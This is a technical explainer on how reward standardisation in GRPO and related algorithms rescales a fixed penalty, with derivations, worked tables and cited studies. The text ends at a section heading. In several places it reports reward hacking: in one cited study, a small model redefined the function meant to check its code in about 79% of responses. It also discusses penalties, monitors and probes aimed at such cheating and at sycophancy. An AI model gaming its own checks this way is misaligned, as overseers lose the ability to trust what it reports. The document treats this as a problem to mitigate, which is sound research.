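# How reward standardisation changes the effective strength of a fixed penalty in reinforcement learning

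## What reward standardisation is and why it affects a penalty

Reward standardisation is a step in many reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models. The algorithm subtracts the mean reward of a set of sampled responses from each reward, then divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, a measure of their spread around the mean. This keeps updates a similar size whether the rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The division also rescales every part of the reward, including any fixed penalty, which is an amount the developer subtracts from the reward of any response that shows an unwanted behaviour. A penalty of 0.2 therefore has little effect when rewards differ by a whole point, but it can dominate the update when they are otherwise identical.

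In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own output rather than from examples to imitate. The score may come from a program that checks a maths answer or runs tests on code, or from a second model trained to predict human preferences.

### How a policy-gradient update works

Most of this training uses policy-gradient methods, where the "policy" is the model being trained. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop. The model generates responses to a set of prompts, and a reward function scores them. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage (A), a signed number for how much better or worse the response did than average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The loop repeats with new responses from the updated model.

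For a response y to a prompt x, the change to the weights θ has this form:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y, and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. The advantage multiplies this gradient. Its sign determines whether the update raises or lowers the probability of y, and its size scales the update. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) express pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and the main reinforcement-learning methods in one equation of this kind, and call the multiplier the gradient coefficient. A penalty in the reward affects the weights only by changing the advantages, so its effective strength is the size of that change.

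Raw rewards work poorly as advantages. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, no response has a negative score, so the update never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, in the simplest case the mean reward. Lambert notes that a baseline that doesn't depend on the response makes updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat this subtraction as uncontroversial and show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation is the step that changes what training optimises.

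### Groups, batches and the divisor

The practice of dividing by the standard deviation is older than the current methods. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, for years the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback. PPO clips each update, which removes the incentive to move a probability far from its old value in a single round. It usually uses a second network, the value function, to predict each response's reward, and this prediction serves as the baseline. Programmers commonly standardise the resulting advantages over the whole batch or the minibatch they are about to train on. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert calls this step advantage whitening and explains that without it, batches with uniformly high or low rewards could produce outsized gradients.

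Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematical problems, does without the value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The set of G responses to one prompt is a group, and all the groups that go into one update make up a batch. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. Each response i in the group receives the advantage

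Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for the rewards of the whole group. Every token in the response gets this same value. The standard deviation in the denominator is the divisor (σ). Most programs add a tiny constant ε to it, 0.0001 in Lambert's sample code, so that the computer never divides by zero.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five responses to a maths problem and a mean reward of 0.6, so three are correct. The standard deviation is 0.49, which gives each correct response an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. If only one of the five had been correct, the mean would have been 0.2, the standard deviation 0.40, and the correct response's advantage +2.0. A correct response has a reward of 1 in both cases, but its advantage depends on the rewards of the other responses.

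When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is common. Bay and Yearick used the solve rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a collection of maths questions, to calculate that 44% of groups of eight responses would be all right or all wrong. *DeLoop* (2026), a study of AI agents that get stuck repeating actions, found that only 2.7% of groups contained any difference in reward when the reward was for exactly matching the right action.

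Training libraries differ in which responses they use to calculate the standard deviation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source library, gives the default as a group of eight responses. If the developer supplies several reward functions, the library adds the rewards, centres the sum and divides it by the group's standard deviation, so a penalty written as a second reward function is divided by the same number as the task score. The library can also take the standard deviation over the batch or skip the division. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, from the documentation for the verl framework, describes the division as part of GRPO, with a setting that turns it off for a variant named Dr. GRPO. AReaL's *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms* gives the batch as the default level for standardising advantages. The strength of a penalty can therefore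 depend on a setting that the person who chose the penalty never checked.

### What fixed penalties are for

A fixed penalty turns the reward into

r = T − λb

The task reward (T) scores the task itself, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The flag (b) is 1 if a detector finds the unwanted behaviour in the response and 0 otherwise. The penalty coefficient (λ) is the amount subtracted from the task reward when a response is flagged. Before the division, λ is measured in points of task reward, so a developer can choose it by deciding how many points a flagged response should lose.

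A fixed penalty can be used to discourage a model from tampering with tests. In *Steering RL Training*, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let its code redefine the function meant to check it. Models trained without any countermeasure exploited the loophole in about 79% of evaluation responses. One countermeasure was a penalty on each response that a monitor flagged, equal in size to the reward for a correct solution. The penalty cancels the task reward, so a flagged cheat that passes the check scores about the same as an ordinary wrong answer. Training used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. The conference abstract of the same work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a set of medical conversations in which the reward partly favours sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

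A penalty can also vary with a detector's score rather than depend on a yes-or-no result. *hacktrace* (2026) subtracts λψ from the reward of every response, where ψ is the score of a probe, a small classifier that checks the model's internal activations for signs of cheating on code. Its experiments set λ to 2 and 10. Comparing a coefficient of 10 with one that only cancels the reward for a correct answer doesn't show which penalty is stronger, because standardisation divides each penalty by an amount that depends on the other rewards in the group.

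Developers also penalise excessive length, either with a fixed deduction above some limit or with one that grows with each extra word. *DeLoop* penalises an agent for each action that continues a loop. The same formula covers breaches of a safety rule, with a classifier that flags responses containing forbidden material. In all these cases the developer wants the model to keep learning the task while it drops the behaviour, so the same update has to include both the penalty and the task reward.

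### One penalty in two groups

Two groups, each with eight responses to one prompt, illustrate the effect of the division. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The detector flags one response in each group, and λ is 0.2 in both. In the first group, all eight answers are correct. In the second, four are correct, including the flagged one, and four are wrong. The table gives the advantages under GRPO, rounded and with a negligible ε. They are calculated with the population standard deviation, which averages the squared deviations over all G responses.

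| | All 8 correct | 4 correct, 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | seven at 1.0, one at 0.8 | three at 1.0, one at 0.8, four at 0 |
| Advantage of an unflagged correct response | +0.38 | +1.10 |
| Advantage of the flagged response | −2.65 | +0.68 |
| Advantage of a wrong response | none in the group | −0.99 |
| Gap between flagged and unflagged correct responses | 3.02 | 0.42 |

The gap in the last row is the effective penalty, the difference in advantage between an unflagged and a flagged response that did equally well on the task. It is about seven times as large in the uniform group as in the mixed one, although the behaviour, the detector and λ are the same. Computing the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, as PyTorch does by default, changes the gaps to 2.83 and 0.39 but not their ratio.

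The flagged response's advantage also differs in sign between the two groups. In the mixed group it is positive, because the four wrong answers lower the mean so far that a correct answer with a deduction of 0.2 is still well above it. The update therefore makes a response with the unwanted behaviour more likely, though it favours the unflagged correct answers more. In the uniform group the advantage is negative, and the flagged response is the only one the update pushes down. That push is more than twice as strong as the push against a wrong answer in the mixed group. If the detector was mistaken, the update pushes this hard against a correct answer that did not have the unwanted behaviour.

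*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies groups whose rewards vary little. The Big-Math estimate suggests that such groups are not rare. In the 44% of groups where every response gets the same task reward, a single flag would supply all of the variation, so the whole update from that prompt would concern the penalised behaviour. This share can also change during a run. As the model masters its training problems, more groups become uniformly correct, and the penalty has more effect even though λ stays the same.

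Researchers who penalise length have met the same problem. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) shows that adding a length penalty to the reward before standardisation distorts the penalty's intended weight. *APR* (2026), which penalises redundant reasoning, finds that training can become less sensitive to the penalty coefficient in groups where all the answers are correct and differ only in length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of a group with 15 correct answers out of 16. Because the advantages in a group always add up to zero, a correct answer there that is longer than average may get a negative advantage, and the update then discourages it. These studies deal with graded penalties, since length varies between responses, but a yes-or-no penalty is also divided by the group's standard deviation.

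Someone setting a fixed penalty, or trying to find out why one failed, therefore cannot judge its strength from λ alone. They need to know how large the penalty is after the algorithm divides by σ. They also need to know whether the update as a whole makes the behaviour less likely, because a flagged response can still have a positive advantage. If the penalty is too weak or too strong, they then have to decide whether to change λ, the divisor, or the point in the calculation at which the penalty is applied.

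## How large a fixed penalty is after standardisation

The penalty's actual size in the update depends on the penalty coefficient λ, how much the task reward varies within the group, the share of responses that are flagged, and whether flagged responses tend to do better or worse at the task than the others.

### The effective penalty

The flag b is 1 or 0, so its mean over the group is the flag rate p, and the mean reward is mean(T) − λp. Subtracting that mean from one response's reward, T − λb, and dividing by σ gives the response's advantage:

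A = [(T − mean(T)) − λ(b − p)] / σ

The divisor is the standard deviation of T − λb. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 has variance p(1 − p), so

σ² = Var(T) + λ²p(1 − p) − 2λ Cov(T, b)

Var(T) is the variance of the task reward, and its square root, σ_T, would be the divisor without the penalty. The middle term is the variance the penalty adds by itself. The covariance Cov(T, b) is positive when flagged responses earn more task reward than unflagged ones, and negative when they earn less. With a yes-or-no flag, the covariance equals p(1 − p)δ, where the task gain δ is the mean task reward of flagged responses minus that of unflagged ones.

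Two responses that did equally well on the task have the same T. If only one of them carries a flag, everything in the numerator cancels except the penalty, and their advantages differ by

effective penalty = λ/σ

By the same reasoning, one point of task reward is worth 1/σ in advantage.

Because σ also depends on λ, doubling λ does not usually double the effective penalty. If flags and task reward are uncorrelated, the effective penalty is λ / √(σ_T² + λ²p(1 − p)). It grows almost in proportion to λ while the penalty's standard deviation, λ√(p(1 − p)), is much smaller than σ_T. Once that standard deviation is much larger than σ_T, the effective penalty levels off near 1/√(p(1 − p)).

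### When the task reward supplies most of the variation

When a group has both right and wrong answers and λ is small, σ is close to σ_T, so the effective penalty is about λ/σ_T. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick give the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of correct answers among G. In a group of eight, this ranges from 0.33 with one or seven correct to 0.5 with four correct, so the effective penalty is roughly two to three times λ.

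*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which applies GRPO to recommendation systems, proves that with 0-or-1 rewards and groups of eight, the scaling from standardisation stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. By Bay and Yearick's formula, this factor rises to about 2 for groups of 16 and 4 for groups of 64, because a single wrong answer among 64 leaves a much smaller standard deviation than one among eight.

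The bound does not hold for rewards with finer steps. In the recommendation task, a reward can be the share of up to 40 people who named the recommended item. If one response in a group matches one person's choice and the rest match nobody's, the standard deviation is very small, and that response gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 people had named its item. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* treats this as a worst case. One run with such rewards diverged, but another, with a control on length, trained normally. A fixed penalty creates the same situation in a task with right-or-wrong scoring, because it adds a step of size λ to a reward that otherwise changes in steps of 1.

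### When the task reward does not vary

If every response in the group earns the same task reward, Var(T) and Cov(T, b) are both zero. The divisor is then λ√(p(1 − p)), and λ cancels:

effective penalty = λ / [λ√(p(1 − p))] = 1/√(p(1 − p))

Any positive λ gives the same advantages. In the earlier example of eight correct answers with one flag, the advantages of −2.65 and +0.38 would be the same if λ were 0.002 instead of 0.2.

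Only the flag rate remains in the formula. The effective penalty is smallest, at 2, when half the responses are flagged, and it rises as flags become rarer. With one flagged response, the effective penalty is 3.02 in a group of eight, 4.13 in a group of 16 and 8.06 in a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. A developer who enlarges the groups to get steadier estimates therefore also increases the effective penalty on a rare behaviour in uniform groups.

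A rare flag creates a wide gap for one response, but the overall update is fairly small and concentrated on that response. Bay and Yearick prove that when rewards take two values, the GRPO update for a prompt points from the worse responses towards the better ones, and its length equals the standard deviation of the 0-or-1 scores. In a group with constant task reward, the unflagged responses are the better ones, so the length is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.33 when one response in eight is flagged and 0.5 when four are.

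*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for rewards based on length. When all the answers in a group are correct, the length term acts at full strength whatever weight the developer gave it. The paper notes that this also happens when all the answers are wrong, although there is then no correct reasoning to shorten. Likewise, with a yes-or-no flag, the model learns only about the flagged behaviour from a problem it cannot yet solve.

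Experiments with a different small reward term support this. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents also received a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, this prediction reward accounted for most of the variation in reward. Wang set its coefficient to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 in separate runs, and the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 in all three, with no trend.

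Advantages of that size are impossible in a group of four, the number of attempts Wang's agents made at each task. With the G − 1 version of the standard deviation, no standardised value can exceed (n − 1)/√n, where n is the number of values in the pool, so the limit for four values is 1.5. Wang's software treated every step of every attempt as a separate sample, which gave pools of up to 200 and a limit of about 14. When an agent takes many steps, the pool may therefore be much larger than the number of attempts, which may also make the penalty on a rare flag much larger.

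λ cancels only when it multiplies the only term that varies. Wang's reward also contained a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. His proof covers the cases where one of the two small terms supplies nearly all the variation, and in both cases the advantages do not depend on λ. When the two terms vary by similar amounts, λ matters again. Similarly, with two fixed penalties, halving both changes nothing in a group with constant task reward, but halving only one changes their relative strength.

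Dividing by a group's own standard deviation removes any factor that multiplies every reward in the group, including one the developer added on purpose. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer the same question about several versions of a photograph. It gives a version more weight when the model answers the other versions correctly. *ViRA* uses one divisor for the whole batch because a separate divisor for each version would cancel this weight.

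### When every response carries the flag

If every response in a group shows the behaviour, p is 1 and b − p is zero for each response. The penalty lowers every reward and the mean by λ, so subtracting the mean removes it. The advantages are the same as they would be without the penalty. The ratio λ/σ can still be calculated, but the group contains no unflagged response to which it could apply.

If the model shows a behaviour every time, a fixed penalty therefore cannot reduce it until sampling produces a response without it. Subtracting the group mean causes this, so leaving out the division by the standard deviation would not help. Once one of eight responses with equal task reward is unflagged, the gap is again 3.02. The unflagged response gets +2.65 and each of the seven flagged ones gets −0.38, which are the values from the group with a single flag with their signs reversed.

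### One flagged response in groups of eight

The table gives the effective penalty when one of eight responses is flagged and that response is correct. Correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and ε is negligible.

| Correct answers in the group | σ_T | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 2.07 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 2.07 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 2.31 |
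| 8 of 8 | 0 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

With λ = 0.2, the effective penalty rises by less than 50% as the number of correct answers goes from four to seven, then becomes five times as large when the eighth answer is also correct. That last increase is 50-fold with λ = 0.02 and only 1.3-fold with λ = 1. Lowering λ therefore weakens the penalty in groups with both correct and wrong answers, but leaves it unchanged in groups where the answers are all correct or all wrong.

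In the 4-correct group with λ = 0.2, Var(T) is 0.25 and the penalty adds 0.04 × 7/64 = 0.0044. The flagged response is correct and only half the group is, so the covariance is positive, at 0.0625, and the last term subtracts 0.025. The total variance is 0.2294, so σ is 0.479 and the effective penalty is 0.2/0.479 = 0.42. If the flagged response is one of the four wrong answers, the covariance changes sign, σ rises to 0.529 and the effective penalty falls to 0.38.

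These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version makes σ about 7% larger in a group of eight, which reduces 3.02 to 2.83. In a group of 64 the difference is under 1%. Papers do not always make clear which version their code uses. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with noisy rewards, derives its formulas for both and reports that the recovered normalisation code used the sample version.

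### When the constant ε matters

Adding ε to the divisor changes the effective penalty to λ/(σ + ε). In a mixed group, where σ is at least about 0.3, an ε of 0.0001 has no visible effect. It can matter only when σ is tiny, which requires both a nearly constant task reward and a very small λ.

When one of eight responses is flagged and the task reward is constant, σ is 0.33λ, so ε halves the effective penalty when λ is about three times ε. Lambert's sample code sets ε to 0.0001, so λ would have to be 0.0003. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, the documentation for another training library, gives a default of 0.000001, so λ would have to be 0.000003. Developers do not normally set penalties that low, so ε does not prevent standardisation from enlarging a small penalty.

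The effect of ε depends on its position in the formula. Some formulas put it under the square root, as Wei and colleagues do when they rescale advantages over a batch. A constant of 0.0001 under the root keeps the divisor from falling below 0.01. In the uniform group, this would reduce the effective penalty for λ = 0.02 from 3.02 to 1.67, while for λ = 0.2 it would still be 2.99.

Slight variation in the task reward has a similar effect. Suppose a reward model gives eight equally good answers scores that vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and this variation is unrelated to the flag. The effective penalties are then again 1.67 and 2.99. λ therefore cancels completely only when task rewards tie exactly, as they can with right-or-wrong scoring. With a learned reward model, λ still affects the effective penalty if it is not much larger than the noise in the scores.

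### How the link between behaviour and success changes the divisor

*The Overthinker's DIET* derives the effect of the division for length penalties in its Appendix B. It starts from a reward equal to the outcome reward minus a weight α times a penalty, and applies GRPO's standardisation to the total. It then assumes that outcome and penalty are approximately independent among the responses to one prompt, which removes the covariance. The penalty enters the advantage with the factor

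α / √(σ_outcome² + α²σ_p²)

where σ_outcome and σ_p are the standard deviations of the outcome reward and of the penalty. With a yes-or-no flag, σ_p is √(p(1 − p)), and this is the uncorrelated formula given above with α in place of λ.

For right-or-wrong outcomes, σ_outcome² equals Ĉ(1 − Ĉ), where Ĉ is the share of correct answers. It peaks at 0.25 when Ĉ = 0.5, so the penalty is weakest on problems the model solves about half the time. On problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, the factor approaches 1/σ_p, which does not depend on α. The table shows the first part of this pattern, though the differences between mixed groups are small compared with the jump at eight correct answers.

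DIET makes α proportional to Ĉ to put strong pressure on easy problems and little on hard ones. Its derivation describes the cancellation as affecting both easy and hard problems, but with this weight it affects only the easy ones. If no answer is correct, α is zero and there is no penalty to amplify. With one correct answer in eight and DIET's base weight of 0.5, α is about 0.06 while σ_outcome is 0.33, so the penalty stays small. A fixed penalty has a constant weight λ, so it is affected on both easy and hard problems.

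The independence assumption causes little error when λ is small. In the 4-correct group with λ = 0.2, DIET's formula gives 0.40, while the exact value is 0.42 if the flagged response is correct and 0.38 if it is wrong. The error can be large when the penalised behaviour is what earns the reward, as with the test tampering in *Steering RL Training*. Suppose three of eight responses pass by cheating, one passes honestly and four fail, and the penalty equals the reward for passing. The three cheating responses then score 0, the same as the failures, and only the honest one scores 1. The exact effective penalty is 3.02, but the formula without the covariance gives 1.44.

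Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) give the general form of the divisor in *CorrGRPO*. If a reward is the sum of several components, its variance is the sum of the components' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of different components. They prove that this holds exactly for every finite group, whether or not the components are independent, and for both versions of the standard deviation, provided the variances and covariances use the same version. For a fixed penalty, the two components are T and −λb, and the formula becomes the expression for σ² at the start of this section.

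Positive covariance between reward components enlarges the divisor and shrinks every advantage in the group, and negative covariance does the opposite. When a behaviour raises both the task reward and the deduction, T and −λb covary negatively. This shrinks the divisor, which enlarges both the penalty and the value of a correct answer. If λ is less than twice the task gain δ, the divisor falls below its value without a penalty, as in the worked example, where σ fell from 0.50 to 0.479.

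Hu and colleagues also give an example with three reward components in which the one with the largest scale accounts for 91% of the sum. They propose a divisor based on correlations to reduce this dominance. The task reward dominates in the same way in a mixed group with a small λ, where it almost entirely determines the divisor that is also applied to the penalty.

### What the division leaves unchanged

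Within one group, standardisation divides the task reward and the penalty by the same σ, so their relative size doesn't change. If a flag subtracts 0.2 and a correct answer adds 1, the flag's effect is still one-fifth as large as the correct answer's after the division. In the 4-correct group, a flag subtracts 0.42 from the advantage and a correct answer adds 2.09. Hu and colleagues state that, for any number of components, the whole group shares one divisor, which preserves the relative weights in the numerator. The same holds in DIET's derivation, where the outcome reward has the factor 1/√(σ_outcome² + α²σ_p²) and the ratio between this factor and the penalty's is still α.

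This seems to conflict with the claim, common in papers on training with several rewards, that standardising the total distorts the weights. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give that claim a precise form. Their Theorem A.3 rewrites the advantage in terms of standardised components, meaning each component minus its own mean and divided by its own standard deviation. A component with coefficient λⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ then has the weight

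λⱼσⱼ / σ

For a fixed penalty, the standardised task reward has a weight of σ_T/σ and the standardised flag has a weight of −λ√(p(1 − p))/σ. With λ = 0.2 and four correct answers, these weights are 1.04 and −0.14. With seven correct, they are 1.01 and −0.20, and with eight correct, they are 0 and −1.

The ratio between these weights changes from group to group because Theorem A.3 uses units of each component's own standard deviation, which differs between groups. In points of task reward, a flag still subtracts one-fifth of what a correct answer adds wherever the group contains both. λ therefore has its intended effect in every mixed group if the developer meant it as a deduction in points of task reward, but not if they meant it as the penalty's share of influence, with each component counting according to its weight.

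Girgis and colleagues observed these shifts in a small simulation. An agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, and the algorithm adjusted the coefficients during training. The coefficients for lava and battery stayed small, but their weights in standardised units were larger and much noisier. Around step 150,000, the goal and lava weights swapped ranks. This is good evidence that the coefficients are a poor guide to influence as measured by the standardised weights, but it does not mean that the amount of goal reward needed to offset touching lava changed within any group.

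Wei and colleagues write that in mixed groups the component with the higher variance dominates after normalisation. That component already dominated the sum before normalisation, because dividing every reward in the group by the same number does not change the balance between components.

Standardisation does change the balance across groups, whichever unit is used, because each group has its own σ. A flag lowers the standardised reward by 3.02 in the all-correct group, while a correct answer raises it by 2.09 in the 4-correct group. Relative to a correct answer in the 4-correct group, the penalty of 0.2 therefore acts like a deduction of 1.45 points in the all-correct group. Since an update adds up the contributions of all the groups in the batch, it penalises the same behaviour by very different amounts depending on the group.

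Changing λ does not restore the balance. In a batch with one 4-correct group and one all-correct group, each with one flagged correct response, raising λ from 0.02 to 0.2 increases the effective penalty about tenfold in the first group and leaves it at 3.02 in the second. The average of the two rises by only 12%, from 1.53 to 1.72. To get this average, the effective penalty has to be calculated separately for each group. Dividing λ = 0.2 by the mean of the two divisors would give 0.73, less than half the correct figure, because the all-correct group has a tiny divisor and contributes most of the average.

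Dividing by σ can also change the strength of the reward relative to terms outside it. Some training runs add a KL term, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference version of itself. Hu and colleagues show that the relative strength changes when a group's advantages are rescaled but the KL coefficient is not. In a group with a small σ, both the fixed penalty and the task reward therefore become stronger relative to the KL term. Hugging Face's library omits the KL term by default, so the effect appears only if the developer turns that term on.

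## Whether the behaviour becomes more or less likely under group, batch or no division

The effective penalty, λ/σ, is the difference in standardised reward between a flagged and an unflagged response that did equally well on the task. Flagged responses often do better or worse on the task than the others, so a large effective penalty doesn't guarantee that the behaviour becomes rarer. Whether it does depends on both the penalty and the task gain δ.

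### The push in one group

The push is the group average of A(b − p). It is positive when flagged responses have higher advantages, on average, than unflagged ones. Inserting the formula for the advantage gives

push = [Cov(T, b) − λp(1 − p)] / σ

and, because the covariance equals p(1 − p)δ,

push = p(1 − p)(δ − λ) / σ

Neither p(1 − p) nor σ can be negative, so the sign of the update depends only on whether the task gain exceeds the penalty. Within a group, dividing by σ changes the size of the update but not its direction.

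In the first section's group with four correct answers, for example, one correct response carried the flag and λ was 0.2. The flagged response earned 1 on the task and the other seven averaged 3/7, so δ was 0.57 and the push was +0.085. Without the division, the push would be +0.041. The update makes the behaviour more likely in both cases, and λ would have had to exceed 0.57 to prevent this.

With only one flagged response, δ depends heavily on chance. If the flagged response had been one of the wrong answers, δ would have been −0.57 and the push −0.16. A developer therefore learns little from the sign of the push in a single small group. But when the task reward runs from 0 to 1, δ cannot exceed 1, so a λ above 1 gives a negative push in every group that contains both flagged and unflagged responses.

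### Two prompts where the divisor decides the direction

An update sums contributions from many prompts, some making the behaviour more likely and others making it less likely. Dividing each group's rewards by its own σ weights each prompt's contribution by 1/σ, which can change the sign of the total.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and a batch has two prompts, and four of the eight responses to each prompt are flagged. On prompt 1, all the flagged responses are correct and score 0.4 after the penalty, while the unflagged ones are wrong and score 0, so δ is 1 and σ is 0.2. On prompt 2, half of the flagged and half of the unflagged responses are correct. Flagged responses score 0.4 if correct and −0.6 if wrong, while unflagged ones score 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, so δ is 0 and σ is 0.583.

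| Divisor | Push on prompt 1 | Push on prompt 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Each group's own σ (0.2 and 0.583) | +0.50 | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| Group means, one σ for the batch (0.436) | +0.23 | −0.34 | −0.11 |

The behaviour becomes more likely only under group division. Without it, the penalty of 0.6 exceeds the average task gain of 0.5, so the total is negative. With group division, prompt 1 counts 2.9 times as much as prompt 2, which raises the weighted average gain to 0.74, more than the penalty.

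Raising λ to 0.75 would not help, because σ shrinks too. On prompt 1 the penalty cancels most of the reward the behaviour earns, so the flagged and unflagged scores move closer together. σ falls from 0.5 without a penalty to 0.2 at λ = 0.6 and 0.125 at λ = 0.75, and dividing by it restores the gap. The push on prompt 1 is therefore +0.50 for every λ below 1. It is zero at λ = 1, where all eight rewards are equal, and −0.50 above that. The push on prompt 2 stays above −0.50, so with group division the sum is positive until λ reaches 1. With no division or one batch divisor, any λ above 0.5 makes the sum negative.

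Group division can also reverse the result in the other direction, making a behaviour shrink when it would otherwise grow. In this example, λ = 0.2 and half of the eight responses to each prompt are again flagged. On one prompt, three of the four flagged responses are correct but only one of the unflagged ones is, so δ is 0.5. On the other prompt, all eight are correct. Without division, the pushes are +0.075 and −0.05, so the behaviour grows slightly. With group division, they are +0.16 and −0.50, so it shrinks, because dividing by the all-correct group's small standard deviation of 0.1 makes its negative push ten times larger.

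Group division therefore has no fixed bias for or against the penalised behaviour. It pushes the policy towards whatever gets the higher reward, after the penalty, in low-σ groups. The dangerous case for a developer is a behaviour that raises reward substantially on some prompts, with a penalty that offsets most of the gain but not all.

### How σ weights prompts when rewards are right or wrong

The weighting follows from Bay and Yearick's result that σ sets the length of the update when rewards take two values, which they call the group-standard-deviation identity. Suppose k of G responses are correct, correct ones earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and there is no penalty. Each correct response then has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ) and each wrong one −k/(Gσ). Multiplying each response's gradient ∇ log π by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

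g = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Here s̄₊ is the mean gradient of the correct responses and s̄₋ is the mean gradient of the wrong ones. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, has σ² in place of σ, so going from Dr. GRPO to GRPO multiplies each prompt's update by 1/σ. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, keeps σ for the remaining groups.

The identity applies to prompt 1 above because its rewards take only two values. Half the responses get the higher reward, so the standard deviation of the split is 0.5. All of those responses are flagged and none of the others are, which gives the push of +0.50. λ had no effect because the identity doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two values. Prompt 2 has four different rewards, so the identity doesn't apply to it, but the push formula still does.

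The weight 1/σ is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on Big-Math with very large groups, prompts with solve rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulated training run with groups of eight, the share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups for these prompts had all correct or all incorrect answers and so contributed nothing.

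Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, which explains the settings of the company's training service Tinker, gives this weighting as a reason to omit the division. It describes the gradients from very easy and very hard questions as disproportionately large, but they are large only compared with those under Dr. GRPO. By the identity, a group with one correct answer in eight still produces a smaller update (0.33) than an evenly split group with the same contrast between right and wrong answers (0.5). Without the division, the figures would be 0.11 and 0.25.

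*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues for the weighting by treating 1/σ as a separate step size for each prompt. It proves, for a simplified model with right-or-wrong rewards, that the curvature of the objective on a prompt is bounded by a multiple of the reward variance. When the variance is small, the curvature is small too, so a longer step is safe. A single divisor for the whole batch cannot adapt the step size to each prompt. The argument concerns how fast the model learns the task, and it assumes a reward with no penalty.

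A fixed penalty makes the weights, 1/σ, far more uneven. Without a penalty, the weight is at most about 3 for a group of eight that contains both right and wrong answers and is rewarded only for correctness. With a penalty of λ on flagged responses, a group of eight correct responses, four of them flagged, has a σ of λ/2. At λ = 0.02, that prompt has a weight of 100 and a push of −0.50.

Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) encountered the weighting problem in *Plan-R1* while training a planner for self-driving cars. Their reward is zero if the planned path causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, and otherwise scores comfort, speed and progress. After pretraining, nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation, and the rewards within those groups differed mainly in secondary matters such as comfort. Rewards varied much more within groups that had a violation. Dividing each group by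 its own σ gave the two kinds of group similar advantages, so the more numerous safe groups pushed training towards comfort. Tang and colleagues divided by a fixed constant instead, so groups with violations kept their larger advantages. Their penalty multiplies the reward instead of being subtracted from it, but the 1/σ weight affects both kinds of penalty in the same way.

### What counts as the batch's standard deviation

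A batch divisor gives all prompts the same weight, so the sum of the pushes has the same sign as with no division. Programs calculate the divisor in different ways, which affects its size.

*C-GRPO* (2026), a method that samples more responses for some prompts than for others, subtracts each group's mean and then takes the standard deviation of all the centred rewards. Hugging Face describes its batch option as the standard deviation of the rewards across the batch. If those rewards are not centred, the standard deviation also includes the differences between easy and hard prompts. In the two-prompt example both groups have a mean of 0.2, so the two methods give the same divisor. The divisors differ for a batch containing the 4-correct and all-correct groups from the first section, whose means are 0.475 and 0.975. With centred rewards the divisor is 0.34, so a λ of 0.2 gives an effective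 penalty of 0.58. With raw rewards the divisor is 0.42 and the effective penalty is 0.47.

The `reinforce_plus_plus_baseline` option in verl subtracts the group mean, copies the result to every token of the response, and then standardises over all the tokens. A response of 2,000 tokens therefore counts ten times as much towards the divisor, σ, as one of 200. If the penalised behaviour makes responses longer, flagged responses affect σ more than they would if every response counted equally.

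Some programs also subtract the batch mean. This shifts every advantage in a group by the same amount, which leaves the average of A(b − p) unchanged, so the push formula holds with the batch's σ.

### Why Adam absorbs a batch factor but not group factors

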